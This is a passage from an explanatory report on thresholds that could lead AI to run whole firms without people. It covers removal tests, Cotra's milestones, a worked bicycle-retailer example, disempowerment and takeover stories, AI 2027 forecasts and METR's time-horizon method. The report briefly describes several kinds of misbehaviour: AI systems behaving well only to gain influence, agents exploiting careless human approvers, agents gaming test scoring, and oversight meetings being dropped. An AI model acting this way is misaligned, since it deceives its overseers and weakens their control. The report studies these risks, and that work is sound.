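# Agent reliability and task-horizon thresholds as triggers for full AI operation of firms

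## What it means for AI to run a whole firm

A firm is under full AI operation when its ordinary work and management continue with no human doing or approving them. So far, firms have mostly used AI as a tool. An employee asks for a draft, a forecast or a piece of code and decides what to do with it. The handover is the shift of a firm's functions from people assisted by AI to AI alone. Many accounts of how AI could lead to catastrophe include this handover, but they differ on what would trigger it. In some, the trigger is a threshold, a level of some measured quantity such as the length of task an AI can finish, its error rate or its cost compared with human staff. In others, AI becomes able to run firms well before firms are willing or ready to let it, so the timing would depend on law, trust and the work of reorganising.

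The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company in which all the workers and managers are AIs, in an essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025). *Why CEOs Need to Prepare for AI-Only Rivals* (Lukic, Kataeva and colleagues, 2025), a Boston Consulting Group article, describes an "AI-only firm" in which an AI chief executive oversees departments of specialised AIs, though no true example existed when it was written.

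### AI agents and the four stages of handover

An AI model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, computer code and other output. An AI agent is an AI model that uses other software, such as a web browser, a mail account or a payment system, to take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. In a marketing example from *AI is the Strategy* (Bohnsack and de Wet, 2025), a text generator writes an advertisement when a marketer asks for one, while an agent finds likely customers, writes to them, studies the replies and changes its approach.

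*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of an AI agent, even among the leading developers. OpenAI emphasizes that agents accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and use of tools. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to work without its user's involvement, and treats this separately from its capability. For example, developers may require a very capable agent to ask before every action but let a weak one do a simple job unattended.

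A hypothetical online retailer sells bicycle parts, employs 20 people and has sales of $10 million a year. Seven employees answer customers, four handle marketing, three choose and price the stock, two maintain the website, two keep the books, one deals with the outside warehouse that stores and ships the goods, and one is the managing director. A customer writes to complain that a brake lever arrived cracked.

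In the first stage, assistance, an employee reads the complaint, decides on a refund and has an AI model polish the reply. In the second, reviewed work, an agent looks up the order, examines the customer's photograph and prepares the refund and reply, and an employee checks both before they go out. In the third, exception handling, agents run all of customer service, settling ordinary complaints alone and passing unusual ones to employees, such as a customer's claim that the lever snapped on the road and caused an injury. In the fourth, full AI operation, agents also handle the injury claim, notify the insurer, withdraw the lever from sale, find another supplier and revise the year's budget, and nobody at the firm does or approves any of this work.

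Scales of this sort are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea machines, and the car industry has its own for self-driving. Feng and colleagues rank agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Bohnsack and de Wet's scale runs from a firm with little or no AI to an "autonomous business model", in which people keep only high-level oversight and rarely intervene.

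Human managers have long handled exceptions too. *Transformative AI and Firms* (Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, 2025) quotes Alfred Sloan of General Motors, who said in 1924, "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." At this stage, agents do the work of Sloan's subordinates, and a human still does Sloan's job.

The last step, from automating each function to running the whole firm, differs in kind from the earlier ones. A firm's functions can be at different stages, with bookkeeping nearly automatic and buying still done by hand. But even when agents run every function separately, AI does not yet run the firm, because somebody has to notice that marketing is promoting a wheel that purchasing cannot restock, and decide which of the two should change its plans. Chatterji and colleagues suggest treating a firm as a network of linked processes, in which a gain at one point may only create a backlog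 at the next. They also think advanced AI differs from earlier digital technology partly because it may reach the executive functions where firms make such choices.

### The removal test

A firm is in full AI operation if everyone in it could stop work tomorrow, with nothing rearranged beforehand, and its orders, purchasing, accounts and planning would go on as before. This test is a better guide to the stage a firm has reached than job titles, because people can keep a title long after they have stopped doing the work.

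A year without staff is a fairer test than a week or two, because it would include a tax return, a Christmas season and probably a supplier's failure. If agents handled only the retailer's customer service, the firm would look healthy for a week or two after the staff left, while the warehouse shipped its remaining stock, but nobody would reorder when it ran out.

Full AI operation, in this report, removes only the people inside the firm, while its customers, suppliers, carriers and courts remain. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra sets a far more demanding standard in a January 2026 post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human died. That would require robots to mine quartz, make chips and repair power stations. AI could fully operate a bicycle-parts retailer long before it reached that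 point.

Because nothing is rearranged, this test measures what the firm has already handed over to agents. If the agents were allowed to take on the vacated work, it would measure what they are able to do. The two can differ. Cotra notes that in the AI industry, an AI system might be capable of running its own supply chain while people still build and maintain the power plants.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

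Cotra's three milestones, set out in another 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, measure ability. They apply to whole sectors of the economy, but they fit a single firm well enough. AI reaches adequacy when removing the humans would no longer stop output entirely, so the AI could just barely keep going alone. It reaches parity when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the humans would, and supremacy when removing the humans would raise output. Cotra's example of supremacy is chess, where a human partner can at best defer to the computer on every move and otherwise hinders it.

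Output can't be split into a share due to people and a share due to machines. In Cotra's farming example, output falls by 100% without people because tractors and harvesters stand still. If farmers lost their machines instead, they would go back to medieval methods, and yields would probably fall by well over 90%. These losses add up to more than 190%, whereas shares would add up to 100%.

Let Y be output with people and AI together, P the output of the people alone, and A the output of the AI alone. Removing the people reduces output by a fraction 1 − A/Y, and removing the AI reduces it by 1 − P/Y. These fractions sum to 2 − (A + P)/Y, which equals 100% only if A + P = Y, meaning that the people and the AI neither help nor duplicate each other. The sum is higher if each needs the other and lower if each can cover for the other.

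The invented figures below apply this to the retailer, assuming that the agents may take over any work the staff leave behind. Sales with both people and AI are 100 in every row.

| Point reached | Sales with AI alone | Sales with people alone | Loss from removing people | Loss from removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 70 | 100% | 30% |
| Adequacy | 5 | 60 | 95% | 40% |
| Parity | 60 | 55 | 40% | 45% |
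| Supremacy | 104 | 30 | −4% | 70% |

At adequacy, the agents keep the website up and reorder some stock, but they order the wrong sizes, refund the wrong people and lose nearly all the firm's business. At parity, they do most of the routine work, but the staff are still worth employing because they haggle with suppliers and can spot a bad batch of brake pads. At supremacy, the staff's checks delay good decisions more often than they prevent bad ones.

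Heavy use of AI, or heavy losses when the AI fails, is weak evidence of how near a firm is to handover. The retailer in the first row already depends on AI for 30% of its sales, yet it could not trade for a month without its people.

The milestones are also hard to see from outside. Cotra expects that nobody will be able to tell when agents reach adequacy in AI research, because nobody would bother to hand the work over to agents that could only just do it. Her working definition of full automation in that field is stricter. The leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%, a number she calls arbitrary. She places that somewhat beyond parity.

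### Hard cases

Suppose the retailer's owner only sets goals: stay in bicycle parts, earn at least 8% on sales, never sell counterfeit goods. Bohnsack and de Wet compare this to a passenger who gives a self-driving car its destination. The firm is in full AI operation if it could carry on for a year while the owner was away. Like a company's shareholders, the owner would then own the firm without running it. The firm is not in full AI operation if the owner sets new goals every week or has to sign off on large decisions. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes agents that run three small digital businesses while a human owner sets the direction. These businesses are still at exception handling because the owner also approves the most important decisions.

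A human who signs whatever the AI proposes is a harder case, and the law may put such a person in every firm for some time. Lukic and colleagues noted in October 2025 that no jurisdiction recognised AI as a legal person, and they expected human founders to go on signing documents and carrying the legal duties. If the retailer loses its signer, sales drop to zero because the bank stops releasing payments, even if the signer's judgment contributed nothing. A better test is to replace the signer with a program that approves everything. If sales hold up for the year, the signature was a formality, and the firm is in full AI operation even though a human carries the legal duties.

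Feng and colleagues reach a similar view by considering risk. They argue that an agent that needs only a simple approval to earn revenue is about as risky as one that needs none. They also worry that bored users will approve carelessly, and that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit this. But a long run of approvals does not prove that the approver is idle, since a director who approves 499 purchase orders and stops the one that would have bankrupted the firm has still managed it.

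A firm with no staff may still have agents that hire people by the hour. Haldar's *The Automatic Corporation* describes this as an intermediate step, in which people who are not employees do the tasks that need humans. Fortune (2026) reports a founder's claim that AI agents already hire staff for real shops and cafés with no human decision-maker. Suppose the retailer's agents hire a freelance photographer for the catalogue. Removing everyone on the payroll would change nothing, since nobody is on it, but the firm would stop getting pictures if the photographer left. This falls short of full AI operation because a human does some of the firm's ordinary work, even though AI does all the management. The parcel carrier, however, counts as a supplier, like the electricity company, because it sells the same service to everyone and directs its own workers.

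The photographer may matter less for questions of control than this verdict implies. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra asks whether the people AI systems still need would have to be experts, or whether the AI could direct them. Agents that can replace one photographer with any of a thousand others depend on human labour without being accountable to any particular human.

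### Possible, profitable and triggering thresholds

A threshold can make handover possible, make it profitable, or trigger it, and people arguing about AI and firms often confuse the three. Adequacy makes handover possible. The retailer's agents can run the firm once they are adequate, but its owner would be foolish to let them.

Profit depends on costs as well as ability. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the retailer keeps 35 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for goods and delivery, and that each of its 20 people costs $60,000 a year. Replacing them all with agents would save $1.2 million in wages and add $300,000 in agent costs, a net saving of $900,000 a year. If nothing else changes, sales of $10 million bring in a margin of $3.5 million, so the owner gains as long as sales fall by less than 900,000/3,500,000, or about 26%. At parity in the table, sales fall by 40%,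 and handover would cost the owner $500,000 a year. Handover becomes profitable somewhere between parity and supremacy, while the people are still adding to sales. With a margin of 20 cents, the break-even fall in sales rises to 45%, and handover would be profitable at parity. Firms with thin margins or expensive staff can therefore gain from handing over to agents that do the job noticeably worse.

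Even a profitable handover may not happen, because the owner may like the staff, the bank may insist on a human contact, or customers may object. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) argues more generally that an agent's ability informs how much freedom an organisation gives it but does not determine it. The retailer could finally hand over because a rival cuts prices, the managing director retires or the law changes. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) recommends that organisations advance from stage to stage only on demonstrated reliability, but a retailer losing customers to a cheaper rival may not wait for that. The thresholds also don't have to be met in a fixed order, since an enthusiast with money to spare can hand over a firm at a loss. Agents' test scores bear directly on whether handover is possible, but estimating when it will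 happen also requires some account of costs and of what makes owners act.

The date when AI starts to run whole firms matters in accounts of AI catastrophe because people may no longer direct or understand what firms do after that. Haldar observes that a modern corporation is already too complex for any one person to hold in mind. While staff remain, the knowledge is spread among them, and any of them can object. Once they have left, the owner may see healthy accounts and have no idea why the agents chose a supplier or dropped a product. The owner can still switch the agents off, but this gets harder as the people who could take over move on. For one seller of bicycle parts this is a private risk, but across banks, power companies and chip makers it becomes what Lukic and colleagues call an erosion of human control over the economy. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could hold firm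 control of the world while still relying on people for key physical tasks. Governments and owners can watch the early cases go wrong and change the rules if firms hand over one function at a time across many years, but if most firms hand over within a few months, the rules in force will be ones that legislators wrote for firms with people in them.

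## What the stories say triggers the handover

Most writers who describe AI taking over the running of firms don't give a measured level of ability at which it would happen. They describe the ability in words, such as software being able to do a manager's job, and rely on competition to explain how the change spreads from firm to firm. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) does define milestones and date them, but they concern research inside AI companies and don't show when a firm in another industry, such as a seller of bicycle parts, would let its last employee go.

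### Competition between firms

One of the best-known versions is the Production Web, from Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). It begins with software that reads a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff and settle some quarrels without them. Companies that leave decisions to people start to fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers and sometimes chief executives. The most automated companies, in fields such as construction and utilities, begin trading with one another. One of them adds software that does engineering, and within a few years most of these companies have replaced all their workers with software and robots.

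In Critch's story, managers can hand over their work only because the software has become good enough to do it. That is a threshold, though Critch gives no test score, error rate or cost for it. Competition then pushes companies whose managers would have preferred to wait into doing the same.

In Critch's other versions of the story, engineers automate their jobs before managers do, or banks automate themselves instead of losing business to digital currencies, but the outcome is the same. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same end whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going if one member wanders off. If he is right, keeping people in one function would not prevent the handover permanently, but it could delay it, because full AI operation has to wait for whichever function is hardest to automate.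 At the retailer, that might be haggling with suppliers or answering an injured cyclist's lawyer.

Critch's fastest version follows decentralised autonomous organisations, which are run by software under self-enforcing contracts. A company releases free bargaining software on day 1. Five of these organisations exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60, and by day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. Critch doesn't specify how well the software has to bargain, so day 1 could fall in any year.

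The last people with any authority in the Production Web are the boards of directors. In reply to critics of the story, Critch explained how they would lose it. An automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that its decisions are what the directors want. The directors come to see these meetings as a drag on the company. In a last step that requires no improvement in the AI, they tell the chief executive to carry on without the meetings, although every board wishes the others would stop doing the same.

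Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from the economy to culture and government. They think people could permanently lose influence over all three without any sudden jump in what AI can do. Companies that insist on strict human oversight lose ground to those that let AI decide on investments and supply chains. Investors prefer AI-driven companies because these can copy a trained AI worker for the price of the computing power. Employing people also brings minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, and few comparable rules apply to AI.

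The stories also include a cause that operates before the AI is ready. A firm that expects AI to take over some kind of work has less reason to train people to do it. For example, a retailer's buyers might retire without successors because the owner assumes that agents will soon choose the stock. In terms of Cotra's milestones, this brings parity closer by reducing what people could do alone. The agents need not have improved, so testing them would not reveal the change.

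Kulveit and colleagues propose measures including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. These would show how far the handover had gone, but Kulveit and colleagues give no level at which it would begin.

### What people can no longer do

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has written two stories in which the turning point is a loss of human ability. In his *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), AI systems start running factories, warehouses and shipping, and at first people can follow what they do. Then the factories mostly make parts for other automated factories, and people can no longer tell a good design from a bad one, so they start to judge by whether the products sell and the investments make money. When something goes wrong, such as an AI financial adviser putting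 a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, people respond with more audits and sensors, which AI systems increasingly build and run.

Human chief executives keep their jobs, but they mainly decide how to delegate, and they get their talking points from AI. If their approval is only a formality, AI already fully operates their companies.

Christiano assumes that AI handles long-term work well enough that companies have to use it to stay competitive. He gives no figure for "well enough", but he guesses that it would take 3 to 30 years to get from a world that seems somewhat weird to the singularity, when change runs far beyond human understanding. The story is near the 3-year end, which feels a little fast to him.

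Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) has even less on when firms hand over. AI gets better and better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profit, and human reasoning gradually loses its ability to compete. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when people agree that things have gone wrong. But he does name one turning point, when society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. After that, any AI systems that had behaved well only to gain influence would have less reason to keep behaving well.

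This threshold concerns how much a firm depends on AI, and a firm can cross it while AI is still too weak to run the firm alone. A firm could measure its dependence by switching its agents off for a week and counting the lost orders. Christiano doesn't suggest a test like this or say what level of dependence should cause worry.

### From the bottom up, or from nothing

Companies in the Production Web lose their managers first, while those in the pyramid replacement scenario start with their most junior staff. Agents learn to do the simplest office work, so firms stop hiring beginners and stop filling the jobs people leave when they are promoted. Eventually the remaining juniors only slow the agents down, but companies dislike mass layoffs, and some wait for a recession or a bad quarter before making them. Better agents then take on longer tasks and replace middle managers. In the end only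 the top executives remain, and at a few firms the board replaces them as well.

Each step in the scenario starts when a new AI system outperforms the people at one rank, so the triggers are a series of ability thresholds. In the scenario's worked example, an AI system in 2030 does any task 20% faster and 10% better than any junior employee. It costs $10,000 a year for each job, a saving of at least 80%, which implies that the employee costs at least $50,000 a year. This is an easy case for an employer because the AI is both better and cheaper. The example does not cover the harder case of an agent that costs much less but does somewhat worse work.

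The stories give no numerical threshold for replacing top executives. Human chief executives might keep an advantage for years through long-range planning, taste and local knowledge. They also have a personal reason to delay, because they can take credit for the savings from replacing junior staff but would lose their own jobs if they recommended replacing executives. That decision therefore falls to the board.

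Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) starts after the handover and assumes AI that can do basically anything a person can. An all-AI company could copy its best engineer as often as it liked and pass whatever one copy learned to the rest. Google, for example, could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of one chief executive. Patel is only 25% sure of this picture and doesn't describe how a firm would get there.

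The essay still bears on the trigger because it suggests that a firm of AIs might beat a firm of people soon after each AI becomes as good as a person. The AIs would have this advantage if copies could share knowledge almost perfectly, and a human manager between them would slow that sharing. A threshold based on how well one agent does one person's job would then put the handover too late. But a thousand copies of one buyer would also share that buyer's blind spots, while having a thousand different buyers gives a firm some protection against them.

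A firm might also have no staff from the start, so there would be no handover. The BCG Henderson Institute asks executives to imagine an insurer with no employees that offers premiums 50% below the competition and settles claims in minutes. In this scenario, an established insurer's shares collapse within hours of the announcement, presumably before many customers have switched. The institute does not know whether such firms are 5 or 15 years away, and it does not say how capable AI would need to be to make them possible.

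### Milestones with definitions

OpenAI's scale of AI progress ends in something close to full AI operation. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the company had shown its staff five levels: chatbots, reasoners that solve problems as well as someone with a doctorate, agents that act for a user over several days, innovators that help with inventions, and organizations, meaning AI that can do the work of an organization. "Several days" is a rough threshold, but OpenAI published no test for any level, and the work of an organization could mean the work of a two-person shop or a car maker. The scale ranks what AI can do, so AI could reach the fifth level without any organization replacing its staff.

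Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, published in April 2025, is much more specific. It follows a fictional AI company through 2027. In March the company has a superhuman coder, an AI that does the work of its best programmers faster and more cheaply. A superhuman AI researcher follows some months later, and by the end of the year the company has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every intellectual task. By June most of the human staff can no longer contribute usefully and some do harm by micromanaging their AI teams, which is essentially what Cotra calls supremacy. Ability drives the sequence, because each milestone speeds up the research that leads to the next, and a race with China discourages the company from slowing down. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year when they wrote the scenario, but their median forecasts were somewhat later.

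Some of the same forecasters now define their milestones by whether a company would rather give up its human staff or its AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test for the Superhuman AI Researcher, which arrives roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best researchers without AI.

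Both definitions compare AI alone with people alone, so they describe forms of parity rather than supremacy. A company that reached either milestone could still have good reason to keep its people, as the retailer does at parity.

The forecasters have revised their dates several times. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found in February that the quantities they had forecast were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the progression from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. Kokotajlo then moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

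A bigger revision came in November 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario. In August, Kokotajlo had estimated a 50% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. Lifland and all his co-authors now think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially.

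Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected much acceleration (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). Anthropic gave METR internal data and interviews with staff, but the public version of the report omits much of the evidence METR relied on most, including the analysis of bottlenecks.

The table sets the stories side by side.

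| Story | Stated trigger | Number, if any | Driving force | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, *What failure looks like* | Society can't recover if automated systems fail together | None | Competition | Gradual, then sudden |
| Christiano, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | People can judge AI's work only by its results | None for ability | Competition between firms and between states | 3 to 30 years |
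| Critch, Production Web | Software can do managers' jobs | None | Competition | A few years |
| Critch, fast version | Release of bargaining software | None for ability | Competition | Months |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Firms with strict human oversight lose ground | None | Competition and cost | Gradual, no dates |
| Pyramid replacement | New AI outperforms each rank in turn | Example: 20% faster, 10% better, 80% cheaper | Ability, cost and competition | One rank at a time |
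| Patel | AI can do basically anything a person can | None | Ability, through copying | Not given |
| BCG Henderson Institute | An insurer with no staff opens | Example: premiums 50% lower | Cost and competition | 5 years away, or 15 |
| OpenAI's five levels | AI can do the work of an organization | Level 5, with no public test | Ability | Not given |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | AI outdoes people at coding, then at AI research | Speed-up of AI research | Ability, with a race between states | About a year |

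### Whether competition can replace a threshold

If competition forces firms to hand over before agents are ready, no measure of agents' ability will predict when they do it. To test this idea, suppose a rival of the bicycle-parts retailer runs on agents and cuts its prices by 5%, and the retailer has to match the cut. Suppose also that the retailer still sells the same number of parts and has $2 million a year of other overheads, such as rent and advertising. These figures are again invented.

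The price cut reduces the retailer's margin from $3.5 million to $3 million. With wages still at $1.2 million and overheads unchanged, a $300,000 profit becomes a $200,000 loss. Replacing the staff with agents would still save $900,000 a year, which would now make up for a 30% fall in sales instead of 26%. The owner can therefore accept slightly worse agents, and has a much stronger reason to act soon.

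But the rival has to make money too. If it has the same costs and, with human staff, would sell as much as the retailer, its margin at the lower price is $3 million. After $300,000 for agents and $2 million of overheads, that leaves $700,000, so it stays profitable only if its agents lose less than about 23% of the sales that people would have made. Its agents must be that good before it can put lasting pressure on anyone. The same applies to Critch's laggards, who fall behind because automated companies already perform better. In such cases competition spreads the effect of an ability threshold from the first firm to the rest, and leaving the threshold out of a story means taking the first firm's success for granted.

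Competition can still lead firms to hand over control before agents are capable enough. Investors might cover the agent-run rival's losses for years, and in Christiano's 2021 story they invest in a boom because they fear missing out, without knowing whether it is a bubble. An agent's worst mistakes may also be rare. Suppose agent-run shops have a 10% chance each year of a ruinous error, such as selling a batch of faulty brakes. After two years 81% of them would still be trading, and by then they could have driven out staffed shops with little cash in reserve. Firms that had stopped training people might then have no one able to take over from the agents. The date of the handover would depend on investors' patience and on how long the faults took to appear, and ordinary tests of agents reveal little about either.

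Competition can also put less pressure on firms than the stories assume. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and resist, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to sway governments and public opinion. That could happen, but they give no reason why it must succeed everywhere. A country that required human directors to approve large decisions could keep its firms at exception handling for a long time.

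Jedlička also expects people to react to advanced AI before it arrives, and he calls the resulting break in social life a social singularity. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. If students believed that agents would soon do all the bookkeeping, fewer would train as bookkeepers, and firms would need agents sooner. The same belief could lead voters to demand a ban. Expectations can therefore hasten or delay the handover, so a story that relies on competition alone is harder to defend.

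### What a number adds

A story without a threshold is very hard to date or to prove wrong. Critch sets the beginning of the Production Web "someday", so the story would not be contradicted if nearly every firm still had human managers in 2035. Kulveit and colleagues likewise give no year by which AI should be making any particular share of corporate decisions. In April 2022, Critch did date a related milestone, predicting that between 2027 and 2033 a technology company would become able to lead almost any industry within about a year of deciding to. That prediction can be proved wrong, but the company's board and chief executive would still make the choice, so it could come true without any handover.

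The *AI 2027* forecasters, by contrast, could check their numbers within a year. They first found that AI was improving more slowly than in their scenario, and later that it was speeding up research sooner. They could not have made either comparison if they had predicted only that AI would become very good at research.

Their numbers depend heavily on judgment, though. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged their 2025 predictions by category, progress came out at 58% to 66% of the expected pace. Treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In April 2026 Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thinks an Automated Coder requires, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3). If, for illustration, the time horizon doubled every four months, the cut alone would bring the milestone forward by about six months.

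By August, Lifland and colleagues were unsure which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up those companies' software engineers. They prefer uplift. They estimate how fast its excess over 1 doubles and extend that trend until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder. In an invented example, if uplift is now 1.5 and an Automated Coder requires 5, the excess has to grow from 0.5 to 4. That is three doublings, or 15 months if each takes five months. Uplift is closer than time horizon to what the companies care about, but someone still has to choose the level that counts as an Automated Coder.

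Like Cotra's milestones, these are hard to see from outside. No AI company is likely to have to choose between its researchers and its AI, so whether it "would rather" fire the researchers will remain a matter of opinion. Even thresholds that a company writes into its own policy are hard to judge. Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, has read METR's report alongside Anthropic's safety policy and thinks the company has already passed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", but she has to hedge.

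A bigger weakness is that the forecasts with numbers concern AI companies, while the stories about ordinary firms have almost no numbers. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, the forecasts about AI research will have been right, but the retailer's owner may still prefer to keep the staff. A fair test of the competition stories would need a prediction that specifies both a level of ability and a delay. For example, it might say that once agents can run an online shop with a loss of less than 20% of its sales, a tenth of online shops will have no staff within three years. If agents took decades to become that good, ability would have been the obstacle. If the shops still had staff three years after agents reached that level, owners would need something besides capable agents to make them act.

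## Length of task as a threshold

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length is measured by the time a human expert needs for the task. METR introduced the measure in March 2025, and it has become the best-known gauge of AI progress, partly because it converts test scores into hours of work, a unit employers already use. It also seems to offer a numerical threshold for when agents could run a firm, which most stories about ordinary firms lack. If running a firm is a task of a certain length, agents should be able to do it once their time horizon is that long.

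### How METR obtains a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and write a program that does it. The longest tasks are projects that take up to 30 hours. Software scores every result, so nobody has to judge the quality of the work.

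METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The 2025 paper drew on more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person took an hour and another took four, the length would be two hours, the square root of 1 × 4. METR had no human timings for 21 of the tasks, so researchers estimated their length.

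Next, each agent attempts every task about eight times (six in later rounds), and METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure. Reviewers also look for attempts in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work.

The last step is to fit a curve to each agent's results. The chance p that the agent succeeds at a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where METR chooses h and β to match the results as closely as possible. This is a logistic curve, which looks like a stretched S when the logarithm of t runs along the bottom of the chart. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%, and in the 2025 paper it was four to six times shorter than the 50% one. With a ratio of five, an agent with a 50%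 time horizon of two hours would have an 80% time horizon of 24 minutes, and it would succeed at a fifth of ten-hour tasks.

When an agent has a 50% success rate, its results fall somewhere between succeeding half the time at every task and succeeding every time at half the tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. An owner who reruns a failed task will therefore often get another failure.

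The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a human expert, not by how long an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so an agent might need only ten hours for a task that takes an expert 40. An agent could also answer the bicycle-parts retailer's email for months without meeting a task that would take a person longer than 20 minutes.

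### From seven-month doublings to less than four

The 50% time horizon of OpenAI's models rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% time horizon of the leading models of those years doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% time horizon doubled at almost the same rate.

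In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Its estimate of the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for the period since 2024. Much of this drop came from the change of tasks. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. The measured pace of progress therefore depends somewhat on which tasks METR includes. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

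The table gives some of the results from the enlarged suite.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
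| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last interval is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra, who now works at METR, counts 19 tasks longer than eight hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

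METR responded on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used a suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

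In January, Cotra's median forecast for the task horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. A month later, because of Claude Opus 4.6, she thought this was far too cautious and guessed more than 100 hours. A working week is near the top of her first range and well below her second guess, although the tasks have changed since both forecasts.

METR's estimate of the doubling time is more trustworthy than its estimates of the time horizons themselves. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, even when it rests on a couple of attempts or on somebody's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without that assumption, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would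 change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could also be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they should.

### Work that needs judgment

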